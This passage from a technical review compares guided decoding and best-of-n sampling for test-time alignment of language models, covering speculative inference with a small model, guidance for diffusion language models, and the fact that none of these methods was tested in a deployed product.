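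*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) combines the two approaches for reasoning problems. It uses soft best-of-n, which picks one of n samples with probability proportional to exp(λ · r) instead of always taking the sample with the highest reward r. A small model generates the samples, and the algorithm corrects for the difference between the small model's probabilities and the base model's. The method was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model alone, and in some settings it also beat soft best-of-n with the base model. It reduced latency by up to 28%.

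The most recent comparison concerns diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a response over several passes instead of generating it from left to right. In *FastGuide* (2026), ordinary guidance raised the reward by 0.6 to 1.0 points over best-of-n but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. In that time, best-of-n could have generated roughly four times as many responses, which might have closed much of the gap. Going from 4 responses to 16, for example, adds about 0.7 standard deviations to the expected reward. The paper's faster method, which reuses earlier computation, takes 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as best-of-n and raises the reward by 0.1 to 0.65 points over it. Guidance can therefore keep a small advantage at roughly equal time, at least on the two models and three benchmarks tested.

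By contrast, best-of-n did better than guidance in Chittepu and colleagues' 2026 test, mentioned at the start. Which method does better at equal computation therefore still seems to depend on the task, the scorer and the reward model that makes the final selection.

None of these experiments tested guided decoding in a deployed product. Mudgal and colleagues mention production systems only to explain why a scorer should keep working when the base model changes. Hu and colleagues describe using a small scorer to guide a large model as representative of real deployment, but they tested it on benchmarks.
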